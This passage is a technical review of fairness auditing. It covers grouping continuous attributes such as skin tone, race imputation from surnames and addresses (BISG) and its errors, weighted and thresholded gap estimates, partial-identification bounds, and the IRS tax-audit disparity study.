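If an auditor needs groups, the data can help to choose them. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, look for the partition that maximises

Σ (share of people in the group) × (group's rate − overall rate)²

This is the same calculation as DPVar, with groups in place of individual values. Merging different ages into one band never raises the result, so the search finds the bands that preserve the most inequality. For the bank in the table, a single cut at 40 or 60 gives 0.005, while cuts at both ages give the full 0.02. Weighting by group size makes the search less likely to put a few people with an extreme rate in their own band.

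The FairGroups algorithm places a fine grid on the scale, calculates the rate for every interval between two grid points, and then tries every combination of cuts. The user chooses the number of groups. A faster alternative applies k-means clustering to the rates in the small intervals. It may put separate parts of the scale in the same group unless the rate only rises or only falls along the scale.

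On 50,000 simulated people with five true bands, FairGroups recovered the bands with a Rand index of 0.99. The Rand index is the share of pairs of people that two groupings treat the same way, either by putting both people in the same group or by separating them. When people were concentrated in the middle of the scale, FairGroups still reached 0.97, but k-means fell to 0.80.

Shilova and colleagues then studied skin tone, as estimated by a proprietary algorithm, in 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained a neural network to predict whether human annotators had labelled each woman "attractive". They acknowledge that this label is biased and chose it only as an illustration. Both the annotators' labels and the network's predictions were less likely to be "attractive" for women with darker skin.

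Earlier research often divided skin tones at a lightness of 60 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). With this cut, both groups had rates close to the overall rate, so an auditor could have concluded that skin tone made no difference. FairGroups chose a different cut, which revealed a clear gap. The criterion rose from 0.045 to 0.079, but these figures are useful only for comparing the two cuts. If 0.045 were a variance, the groups' rates under the first cut would typically be about 21 percentage points from the average, but they were close to it.

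A second comparison used the individual typology angle, which combines the lightness of the skin with its position between blue and yellow. The Fitzpatrick scale, widely used in dermatology, divides this angle into six types. Inequality was greater across six groups chosen by FairGroups (0.092) than across the six Fitzpatrick types (0.078). When Shilova and colleagues divided skin tones by both lightness and hue, the FairGroups partition contained two disadvantaged groups, compared with one among the four standard groups. The rate in the additional group was about 20 percentage points below the overall rate, while the rate in the corresponding standard group was close to the overall rate.

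A search for the largest gap will find some gap even in random data, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the search. Choosing the groups on one dataset and testing them on another is a good safeguard. Shilova and colleagues chose six groups on CelebA and tested them on 26,906 photographs from a second collection, FFHQ. These groups showed nearly as much inequality on FFHQ as groups chosen on FFHQ itself, and the two partitions had a Rand index of 0.92. The pattern is therefore stable across photographs, although the same models made the predictions for both collections.

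They also used the groups to correct the predictions, by adjusting the scores in each group towards a common distribution:

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | HGR between predictions and skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.3% | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick types | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

The choice of groups greatly affected fairness but hardly affected accuracy. The correction requires each person's skin tone at prediction time, which many organisations don't have. Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly because the skin-tone estimates are not public.

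Skin tone can be studied without dividing people into groups. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) models the typology angle as a continuous distribution and tests whether training weights based on that distribution can compensate for under-represented tones.

### Equal averages with unequal spread

GDP and DPVar compare only average predictions, so they ignore differences in how widely predictions are spread, which can produce unequal approval rates when a bank applies a cut-off. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two groups. Everyone in the first group has a prediction of 0.5. In the second, four people have 0.4 and one has 0.9, so the average is also 0.5. A bank that approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5 approves all of the first group and 20 per cent of the second.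 With a cut-off of 0.6, it approves nobody in the first group and still 20 per cent of the second.

One proposed measure is the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves, which show the share of people at or below each prediction. It equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The area is 0.16 in the example, and it is zero only if the groups have the same distribution. For a continuous attribute such as age, an analyst can calculate the area between the curve at each age and the curve for everybody, then average over ages. This average is the EIPM of the final prediction when V contains every function whose slope stays between -1 and 1.

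Equal spread is not always desirable. In job recommendation, for example, Petrulionyte and colleagues want average recommended salaries to be similar across demographic profiles. Forcing the distributions to be identical could remove differences that reflect people's preferences, such as for remote work or a short commute.

Some methods equalise only the part of the distribution that matters. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) requires parity at chosen cut-offs or quantiles, and this requirement approaches full equality as more of them are added. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) requires parity only in the tails, which suits decisions that affect only people with the highest or lowest predictions.

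### Equal averages with unequal errors

Equal approval rates at every age also don't guarantee that people who would repay have an equal chance of a loan. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants aged 30, of whom 50 would repay, and 100 aged 60, of whom 80 would repay. It approves 50 people of each age, all of whom repay. GDP is zero, but the bank has approved all of the 30-year-olds who would repay and only 62.5 per cent of the 60-year-olds who would.

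*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* extends GDP to equal opportunity by restricting both averages to people with Y = 1:

GEO = E[ |E(D | S, Y = 1) − E(D | Y = 1)| ]

The paper averages over the whole population's distribution of S, so both ages count equally here. The overall approval rate among people who would repay is 100/130, or 77 per cent. The rates for the two ages differ from it by 23 and 14 percentage points, so GEO is about 0.19. Estimating GEO uses only people who would repay, so it needs more data than estimating GDP to the same precision.

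*FairReweighing* (2025) addresses separation, a form of equalised odds that also covers numerical outcomes. The paper measures violations with conditional mutual information, which is zero only when separation holds. When the attribute is continuous, the paper uses a regression model to approximate this quantity.

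## What happens when inferred probabilities stand in for people's true groups?

A lender with no record of its applicants' race can estimate how often each racial group gets a loan by inferring the probability that each applicant belongs to each group. In the United States, the usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address. The estimated gap between groups in how often they get loans can be too large, too small or correct, depending on how the lender treats people who have the same surname and address but belong to different groups.

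### How BISG works

The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of every surname held by at least 100 people. Some surnames indicate race much more reliably than others. *Estimating Missing Race and Ethnicity Data with Surname and Geolocation* (Tessin, 2022) reports that 98 per cent of people named Zhou in the 2010 census were Asian or Pacific Islander, while 71 per cent of Smiths were white and 23 per cent were Black.

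BISG takes each group's share of the surname and multiplies it by the share of that group who live in the person's area. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups.

Online College Math Teacher's *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) gives the racial probabilities for someone named Johnson in Essex County, New Jersey. They imply that a Black American is 6.62 times as likely as a white American to live in that county.

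| Group | Share of Johnsons | Likelihood of living in the county (white = 1) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.544 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.177 |
| Black | 0.344 | 6.62 | 2.28 | 0.739 |
| Hispanic | 0.027 | 2.76 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| Asian | 0.007 | 1.91 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Other | 0.077 | 2.19 | 0.170 | 0.055 |

Based on the surname alone, this person is more likely to be white than Black, but adding the county reverses that. An extended version of the method, BIFSG, adds a third factor for the first name. If this person's first name is Mary, the probability of being Black falls slightly, to 0.716.

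The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has used BISG to check lenders for discrimination. When it can, it uses areas much smaller than a county. According to its report *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the CFPB left out anyone whose surname was not on the census list, about 10 per cent of the population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) fills this gap with a model that learns from the listed surnames and predicts race for unlisted ones.

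BISG assumes that surname and place are independent given race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that once we know someone is white, learning that their surname is Smith should not help us predict where they live. The formula can therefore use the share of all Black Americans who live in Essex County, instead of the share of Black Americans named Johnson who live there. The assumption is often false, for instance because relatives who share a surname tend to live near each other. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) replaces the assumption with state voter file data on where people with each surname live.

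### Where the probabilities are wrong

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that included the applicant's race. The table sorts some applicants by their inferred probability of being Hispanic.

| Inferred probability | Applicants | Average probability | Share who reported being Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 176,116 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10–20% | 1,720 | 14% | 9% |
| 50–60% | 597 | 55% | 47% |
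| 80–90% | 1,788 | 86% | 75% |
| 90–100% | 6,526 | 97% | 90% |

The last two columns would match if the probabilities were calibrated, but the probabilities are too high in every band above 10 per cent and too low in the band below 10 per cent, which contains 15 per cent of all the Hispanic applicants. These errors mostly cancel in the total, so the estimated number of Hispanic applicants is only 4 per cent too high.

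One likely cause is that census figures describe everyone in an area, while mortgage applicants are a select group, probably with higher incomes than their neighbours. In 2010, Hispanic people made up 14 per cent of US adults but only 7 per cent of mortgage applicants. For Black people, the figures were 12 and 6 per cent. A lender with mostly wealthy customers could therefore expect BISG to overestimate how many of its customers are Black or Hispanic.

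BISG also works much better for some groups than for others. In the CFPB's data, the correlation between inferred probability and reported race was 0.70 to 0.83 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, but about 0.05 for Native American and multiracial applicants, for whom the probabilities were almost useless.

Errors also differ by sex and age. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared inferred with self-reported race for voters in six southern US states. The most likely race given surname, first name and address was correct for 65 per cent of Asian men and 55 per cent of Asian women, and for 86 per cent of Hispanic men and 79 per cent of Hispanic women. The gap between Hispanic men and women was 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50.

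Marriage explains much of the difference. About 13 per cent of Asian women in the data shared the surname of a partner of another race, and without them the gap between Asian men and women fell from 9.6 to 4.9 points. North Carolina's records also show the earlier surnames of voters who changed theirs. For Hispanic women who had taken the surname of a man of another race, predictions were correct for 11 per cent using the current surname and 51 per cent using the earlier one. Among people with a typically white surname, the share who are Hispanic or Asian can therefore be higher for women than for men, but the census surname table gives both the same probability.

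In Lebanon, location causes the same kind of error. Married women keep their surnames, but the state moves their voter registration to their husband's home district. Dasanaike found that, for women registered on another sect's list, a method combining name and district correctly identified the religious sect of only 29 per cent, compared with 52 per cent using names alone.

### The thresholded and weighted estimates

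An auditor can use probabilities to estimate each group's approval rate in two ways. The thresholded estimate assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and treats those assignments as correct. It leaves out anyone who doesn't exceed the cut-off for any group. The weighted estimate compares membership-weighted rates, in which each person counts toward every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.

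Chen and colleagues compare the two using the example of a lender that serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group a is better off overall because more of its members live in the high-income neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood | Group a | Approved | Group b | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 70 | 49 (70%) | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Low-income | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |

The lender approves 55 of the 100 people in group a and 45 of the 100 in group b, so the true gap is 0.10. But within each neighbourhood, group b has the higher approval rate.

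Suppose an auditor knows only where each applicant lives. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood has a probability of 0.7 of belonging to group a, and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood has a probability of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor assigns everyone in the first neighbourhood to group a and everyone in the second to group b. The lender approved 73 people in the first and 27 in the second, so the thresholded estimate of the gap is 0.46. With a cut-off of 0.75, the auditor could not classify anybody.

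In the weighted estimate, each of the 73 approvals in the high-income neighbourhood counts 0.7 towards group a, and each of the 27 in the low-income neighbourhood counts 0.3. Group a therefore gets 59.2 approvals for a total weight of 100, and group b gets the other 40.8 approvals.

| | Group a | Group b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Weighted estimate | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0.184 |
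| Thresholded estimate | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

### What the weighted estimate misses

Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the error in the weighted estimate. Let A be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, let p be the group's share of the population, and let Z stand for the proxies. If the probabilities are calibrated, then in a large sample

weighted rate − true rate = −(average of cov(A, D | Z)) / p

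The term cov(A, D | Z) is the covariance between true membership and approval among people with the same proxies. In the example, these are people who live in the same neighbourhood.

The formula follows from a standard rule that splits the covariance between membership and approval into two parts:

cov(A, D) = cov(P(A | Z), D) + average of cov(A, D | Z)

The first part reflects differences between neighbourhoods and the second reflects differences within them. For group a, the values are 0.025 = 0.046 − 0.021. By the gap identity, dividing by p(1 − p), here 0.25, gives

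0.10 = 0.184 − 0.084

The left side is the true gap, and 0.184 is the weighted estimate, which includes only the part that comes from differences between neighbourhoods. It leaves out the 0.084 in the opposite direction that comes from treating group b better within each neighbourhood.

The weighted estimate therefore overstates the gap when the lender treats the disadvantaged group better than other people with the same proxies, as in this example, and understates it when the lender treats the group worse.

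The size of the error also depends on how informative the proxies are. Among people with the same probability π of belonging to group a, the covariance is π(1 − π) times the difference between the approval rates of members and non-members. In both neighbourhoods this is 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.021. If the neighbourhoods were 95 and 5 per cent group a, the same difference in approval rates would give a covariance of about −0.005.

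The formula assumes calibrated probabilities. When an auditor uses BISG, the calibration errors described above can add to this error or offset it.

### Why thresholding can add to the error

The thresholded rate for a group can be wrong for two reasons. Some of the people assigned to the group don't belong to it, and some of its members are missing. Chen and colleagues derive a formula with three terms, which simplifies to two:

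thresholded rate − true rate = (share wrongly included) × Δ₁ − (share missed) × Δ₂

The share wrongly included is the proportion of people assigned to the group who don't belong to it, and the share missed is the proportion of true members whom the cut-off leaves out. Δ₁ is the approval rate of the wrongly included people minus that of the correctly assigned members, and Δ₂ is the same difference for the missed members.

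In the example, 30 per cent of the people assigned to group a really belong to group b. The lender approves 80 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of the correctly assigned members, which raises the estimated rate by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The cut-off also leaves out the 30 per cent of group a who live in the low-income neighbourhood. The lender approves only 20 per cent of them, so their omission raises the estimate by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Together, the two errors raise the estimate for group a from 0.55 to 0.73 and lower the estimate for group b from 0.45 to 0.27.

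Most of the error comes from the people the cut-off misses. Thresholding can cause error even if the lender treats neighbours identically. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the neighbourhoods have the same make-up as before, but the lender approves everyone in the high-income one and nobody in the low-income one. The true gap is 0.40. The weighted estimate matches it because the lender treats everyone within each neighbourhood the same, but the thresholded estimate is 1.

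### The test on mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records include each applicant's race, the decision and the census tract (a small area used for statistics), but not the surname, so they used the racial make-up of the tract's adults as the proxy. For example, every applicant from one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, had a probability of 0.86 of being white, 0.10 of being Black, 0.02 of being Hispanic and 0.01 of being Asian or Pacific Islander.

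The thresholded estimate of the approval rate was about right for white applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so it overstated the gaps. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was a large majority than elsewhere, and the cut-off left out many of those who lived elsewhere. A stricter cut-off generally made the overstatement worse. It also raised the share of people left unclassified, from 6.5 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63 per cent at 0.9.

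The weighted estimate, by contrast, understated the gaps. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the weighted estimate missed this difference.

These results do not mean that a cut-off of 0.5 is the best choice, because Chen and colleagues found that its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other. The pattern also differed for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas. For them, the thresholded estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the cut-off, while the weighted estimate was only slightly too low. Tract shares describe all adults, not just mortgage applicants, so poor calibration may explain part of the errors.

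The CFPB had warned that cut-offs could make gaps look smaller. It found that an 80 per cent cut-off classified 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, 25 per cent fewer than the 11,073 who had reported being Hispanic. Random errors in group labels tend to shrink gaps because they make the groups more alike. In the mortgage data, however, the errors depended on where people lived, which also affected their chance of approval.

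### Newer evidence from insurance and business lending

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) separated these two effects using records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They assigned each voter the average car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. They compared prices by self-reported race and by each person's most likely race, inferred from surname, first name and address. The table shows how much higher each group's monthly price was than that of white voters.

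| Group | Reported race | If wrong labels only mixed the groups | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Xin and colleagues calculated the middle column by replacing each person's price with the average for their true group and then comparing the inferred groups. Wrong labels alone would have reduced every gap, but the measured gap for Black voters was 29 per cent larger with inferred race than with reported race. They attribute this to labelling errors that vary with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions, which are also related to prices.

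After controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black voters still depended on which race data were used. It was $1.74 with reported race and $2.27 with inferred race. Because everyone of the same age and sex in an area had the same price, this test could not detect differences in treatment between neighbours. A weighted estimate should do better on such data if the probabilities are calibrated.

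Inferred race can also hide disparities. *STRATA* (2025) cites research by Greenwald and others on small-business lending, in which proxy errors biased the estimated approval gap by up to 43 per cent. Xin and colleagues report that the estimated gap in that research was smaller than the true one. An auditor who applies a cut-off therefore can't assume that the estimate is too high, or that it is too low.

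### What this means for fairness constraints

The weighted parity rule requires zero covariance between the scores and the decisions. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, this makes the first part of the split zero but leaves the second part unchanged. The true gap is then

true gap = (average of cov(A, D | Z)) / (p(1 − p))

Suppose the lender in the two-neighbourhood example changes its approval rates as follows.

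| Neighbourhood | Group a | Group b | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 47% | 57% | 50% |
| Low-income | 43% | 53% | 50% |

The lender now approves half of each neighbourhood, so both weighted rates are 50 per cent and the lender satisfies the rule exactly. But it approves 45.8 per cent of group a and 54.2 per cent of group b. The true gap is −0.084, the same amount that the weighted estimate missed before. Training a model to satisfy the rule doesn't penalise this gap, because differences in approval rates between the groups within a neighbourhood don't affect the weighted rates.

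The missing part is zero if members and non-members with the same proxies have the same approval rate. Chen and colleagues point out that this is always true when the decision depends only on information included in the proxies. For example, if a model uses income and debts, an auditor could infer race from income, debts, surname and address. People with identical proxies would then always get the same decision, so the decision could not covary with race among them. When Chen and colleagues simulated loan approvals that depended only on income and used income as the proxy for race, the weighted estimate was unbiased, as expected.

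BISG doesn't meet this condition for most lending models because it leaves out income and debts. Adding them requires a dataset that records income, debts and true race for a population similar to the lender's applicants, and the lender may not have one. The condition can also fail if staff can override the model based on information that isn't in its data.

The missing part is also zero if the proxies identify everyone's group with certainty, or if differences in favour of a group in some areas exactly cancel differences against it in others. An auditor without true labels can't check for such cancellation, but may still be able to calculate limits on the true gap.

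### Equal opportunity and predictive parity

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers approval rates. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) extends it to other rates, including those behind equal opportunity and predictive parity. The error depends on how far the probabilities are from true group membership, on average, within each of two sets of people. For equal opportunity, these are the deserving people who get a positive decision and those who don't.

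Suppose 100 applicants would repay and the bank approves 80 of them. One group has 20 members among the approved and 10 among the refused, so its true approval rate is 20/30, or 67 per cent. The inferred probabilities of membership add up to 22 among the approved and 8 among the refused. The total of 30 is correct, but the weighted approval rate is 22/30, or 73 per cent. The probabilities are on average 0.025 too high for approved people and 0.1 too low for refused people, and both errors raise the estimate.

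Equal opportunity also makes calibration harder. A BISG probability describes everyone with a certain surname and address, but equal opportunity concerns only those who would repay. If members and non-members of a group with the same surname and address repay at different rates, probabilities that are calibrated for all applicants will not be calibrated for those who would repay.

### A correction that fails for married women

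*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* argues that the condition for an unbiased weighted estimate will often fail, because race affects so many parts of life. It proposes an alternative, BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. BIRDiE can then use differences in outcomes between surnames to estimate differences between races.

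Better name data can improve such estimates, though not for every group. *ℓBISG* (2026) infers race from separate lists of names for each group. Adding first names reduced the average error for Black voters from 2.3 to 0.8 percentage points in Florida and from 2.6 to 1.4 points in North Carolina. But it increased the average error for one of the four groups in Florida and two of the four in North Carolina.

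Married surnames violate BIRDiE's assumption, because a wife's surname can reveal her husband's race. Dasanaike found that, among Asian women registered with either main party, 52 per cent of those with an Asian partner were Democrats, compared with 35 per cent of those with a white partner. Many of the women with white partners have typically white surnames, so they count for little in estimates for Asian women.

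Dasanaike derives a formula for the resulting error in a weighted estimate:

error = m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁) / (m a₁ + (1 − m) a₀) × δ

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. These women have an average inferred probability a₁ of belonging to the group, and the group's other women have an average of a₀. The average outcome is δ higher for the group's other women than for those with such a surname. If m is 0.2, a₁ is 0.2, a₀ is 0.7 and δ is 15 percentage points, the estimate is 2 points too high. The formula leaves out women of other races who have some probability of belonging to the group.

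The formula predicts an error of 1.6 points for the Democratic share of Asian women in the three states that record party registration. Combined with census data on marriage, it predicts an error of 0.9 points in California but 3.0 to 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, where few Asian people live and many Asian women have husbands of another race.

BIRDiE did not remove the problem. It estimated a 9.4-point difference in Democratic registration between Asian women and men, when the true difference was 5.2 points. These are political outcomes, but the same error could occur with loans if women who marry outside their group have different approval rates from other women in that group.

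Dasanaike tried to correct the estimates by using maiden names, which some women record as their middle names. When no maiden name was available, Dasanaike left out the surname of any woman who shared it with her partner. This reduced the error in the difference between Asian women and men from 4.2 to 1.2 points. But it increased the error in the turnout gap between Black women and men from 0.3 to 1.0 points, because the discarded surnames had helped identify Black women.

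## How precisely can the true gap between groups be known from probabilities?

In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender approved 73 of the 100 applicants in the high-income neighbourhood, where 70 people belong to group a. It approved 27 of the 100 in the low-income neighbourhood, where 30 people belong to group a. An auditor with only these figures can't tell that the true gap is 0.10, but can calculate the largest and smallest gaps consistent with them.

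### The range that two datasets allow

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes the auditor's task as combining two datasets. The lender's records link proxies to decisions, and a second dataset, such as the census, links proxies to groups. Neither contains both a person's group and the decision about that person, and the auditor cannot join the two because they share no identifier.

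For each neighbourhood, the auditor therefore knows the totals of a table but none of its inner cells.

| High-income neighbourhood | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | ? | ? | 73 |
| Refused | ? | ? | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

One more number would complete the table, because the other cells would follow by subtraction. Group b has only 30 members here, so at least 43 of the 73 approved applicants must belong to group a, and at most 70 can. In general, if a group makes up a share π of the people with certain proxies and the lender approves a share d of them, the share who are both members and approved lies between

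max(0, π + d − 1) and min(π, d)

In the low-income neighbourhood, this gives between 0 and 27 approved members of group a. Across the neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 43 and 97 of group a's 100 members. It approved 100 people in total, so it approved 57 members of group b if it approved 43 of group a, and 3 if it approved 97. The true gap is therefore between −0.14 and 0.94.

Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity to a set of values without determining it. Kallus and colleagues prove that the range is as tight as possible. Every gap inside it is consistent with both datasets, so collecting more applications of the same kind would not shrink it. The range contains the weighted estimate of 0.184, the thresholded estimate of 0.46 and the true gap.

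The range shrinks to a single value only if, among people with the same proxies, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. Better proxies narrow the range. If the neighbourhoods were 95 and 5 per cent group a and their approval rates were unchanged, the gap would lie between 0.36 and 0.56. For equal opportunity, the range must also allow for uncertainty about how many members of each group would repay.

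### Mortgages and warfarin

Estimates based on proxies can have large consequences. Kallus and colleagues note that the CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

One test used 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, made by white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. The proxies for race were county, income, or both. Each range for the gap between one group and the rest contained the true gap but also zero, so an auditor could not have told which had the advantage. Adding income to county hardly helped. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges.

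An auditor can narrow the range of possible gaps by making stronger assumptions. Kallus and colleagues assumed that race and decisions are related in similar ways among people with similar incomes. With income as the only proxy, this ruled out a much lower approval rate for white applicants than for Black applicants, but it left the size of any gap in the other direction very uncertain. An auditor can't test the assumption with the two datasets alone.

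Kallus and colleagues had better proxies in their second study, which examined an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for 4,891 patients. They used genetic variants that help to predict both the right dose and a patient's race. The range of possible gaps was then narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. But even after adding the patients' other medicines as proxies, they couldn't tell whether white or Black patients fared better.

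### The regression estimate

Elzayn and colleagues obtain narrower limits by using a small sample of people whose true group they know. Their method compares the weighted estimate with a second one, the regression estimate. Let S be each person's inferred probability of belonging to the group. The regression estimate is the slope of the straight line that best fits decisions against these probabilities:

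regression estimate = cov(S, D) / var(S)

Extending the line to S = 0 and S = 1 gives estimated approval rates for non-members and members. In the example, approval rises from 0.27 where S is 0.3 to 0.73 where S is 0.7, so the slope is 0.46/0.4 = 1.15. The estimated approval rates are then 107.5 per cent for group a and −7.5 per cent for group b, which are impossible.

The gap identity gives the weighted estimate as cov(S, D) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the group's share of the population. This has the same numerator as the regression estimate but a larger denominator, here 0.25 instead of 0.04. The weighted estimate is therefore closer to zero, unless every probability is 0 or 1, when the two are equal.

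If the probabilities are calibrated and the sample is large, the errors of the two estimates are

weighted estimate = true gap − (average of cov(A, D | S)) / (p(1 − p))

regression estimate = true gap + (average of cov(S, D | A)) / var(S)

The first covariance is positive if members are approved more often than non-members with the same probability. The second is positive if, within each true group, people with higher probabilities are approved more often.

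The first formula is the earlier one for the weighted estimate, with S in place of the full set of proxies. To prove the second, we split the covariance between probability and decision by true group:

cov(S, D) = average of cov(S, D | A) + covariance between the group averages of S and D

With only two groups, the last term equals p(1 − p) times the true gap in approval rates times the gap in average probability. The gap in average probability is cov(A, S) / (p(1 − p)). Calibration means that the average of A among people with probability S is S, so cov(A, S) = var(S). The last term is therefore the true gap times var(S), and dividing the equation by var(S) gives the formula.

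The bracketing theorem follows directly. If both average covariances are positive, then

weighted estimate ≤ true gap ≤ regression estimate

If both are negative, the order is reversed. The signs also show the direction of the gap. The weighted estimate is always closer to zero, so it can be the lower limit only if neither estimate is negative.

### When the bracket misses the truth

In the two-neighbourhood example, the covariances have opposite signs. The first is −0.021, so the weighted estimate is too high. The second is 0.042, because within each group, people in the high-income neighbourhood do better. This makes the regression estimate too high by 0.042/0.04 = 1.05. The weighted estimate is 0.184 and the regression estimate is 1.15, both above the true gap of 0.10.

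The lender could instead approve 76 per cent of group a and 66 per cent of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 34 and 24 per cent in the low-income one, with everything else unchanged. Each neighbourhood's overall approval rate would be the same as before, so both estimates would stay the same. But the true gap would now be 0.268, which is inside the bracket. The auditor's two datasets would be identical in both cases, so the auditor could tell which case is real only from data on people whose group is known.

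To check the first sign, the auditor sorts the labelled people into bands with similar probabilities, calculates the covariance between true membership and decision in each band, and averages the results. To check the second, the auditor calculates the covariance between probability and decision separately for members and non-members, then averages the two. Each average also needs a statistical test, because its sign could be due to chance.

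A labelled sample also gives a direct but imprecise estimate of the gap. With 1,500 people split evenly between two groups and approval rates near one half, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. A sample of this size may also be too small to establish the sign of one of the covariances. This is a minor problem with good proxies, because a covariance close to zero means that the corresponding estimate is close to the true gap. With weak proxies, var(S) is small, so even a tiny covariance can produce a large error in the regression estimate.

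The labelled people must also resemble everyone else, and volunteers may not. If the labels show that the probabilities are poorly calibrated, Elzayn and colleagues suggest fitting a straight line that predicts true membership from the probabilities, then replacing the probabilities with its predictions. To measure equal opportunity, an auditor carries out every step using only people who would repay.

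### The test on voters

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method in six US states that record voters' race: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. In each state, they trained a model to predict who voted in the 2016 general election. They then measured gaps between Black and other voters in a sample of 150,000 people, inferring each person's probability of being Black from their name and address. The method used the true race of only 1,500 people, or 1 per cent of the sample.

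The tests covered the gap in positive predictions overall, among voters and among non-voters. Allowing for sampling error, the limits contained the true gap in every case. So did the ranges from Kallus and colleagues' method, but the new limits were 3.8 times tighter on average and up to 5.5 times tighter. The new limits almost always showed which group had the higher rate. The older ranges couldn't, because they consistently stretched from about −0.5 to 0.5. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the older method uses no labelled people, but it shows how much 1,500 labels can add.

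### Racial disparities in US tax audits

The best-known application of the bracketing theorem is a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which does not record taxpayers' race. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), the study grew out of an order President Biden signed on his first day in office, which required federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists worked with a Stanford team to apply the order to tax audits.

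*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had audited 780,627 of them, or 0.53 per cent. The researchers inferred each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The average probability was 12.2 per cent, the same as the Black share of the US population.

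To test the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include race. Among people with similar probabilities of being Black, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Within each racial group, it audited people with higher probabilities more often. Both covariances were clearly positive, and they remained so when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

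The weighted estimate of the IRS audit rate was 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. These estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The method of Kallus and colleagues could not establish which group had the higher audit rate.

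The result depends on whether voters in North Carolina are representative of taxpayers elsewhere. Voter records from six other states gave similar signs, although fewer taxpayers matched. The gap was also similar in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, and when the researchers inferred race from location alone.

Much of the disparity involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and is paid out even when it exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audited people who claimed the credit more than four times as often as people who didn't, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it. But this difference in claiming accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. About 70 per cent arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

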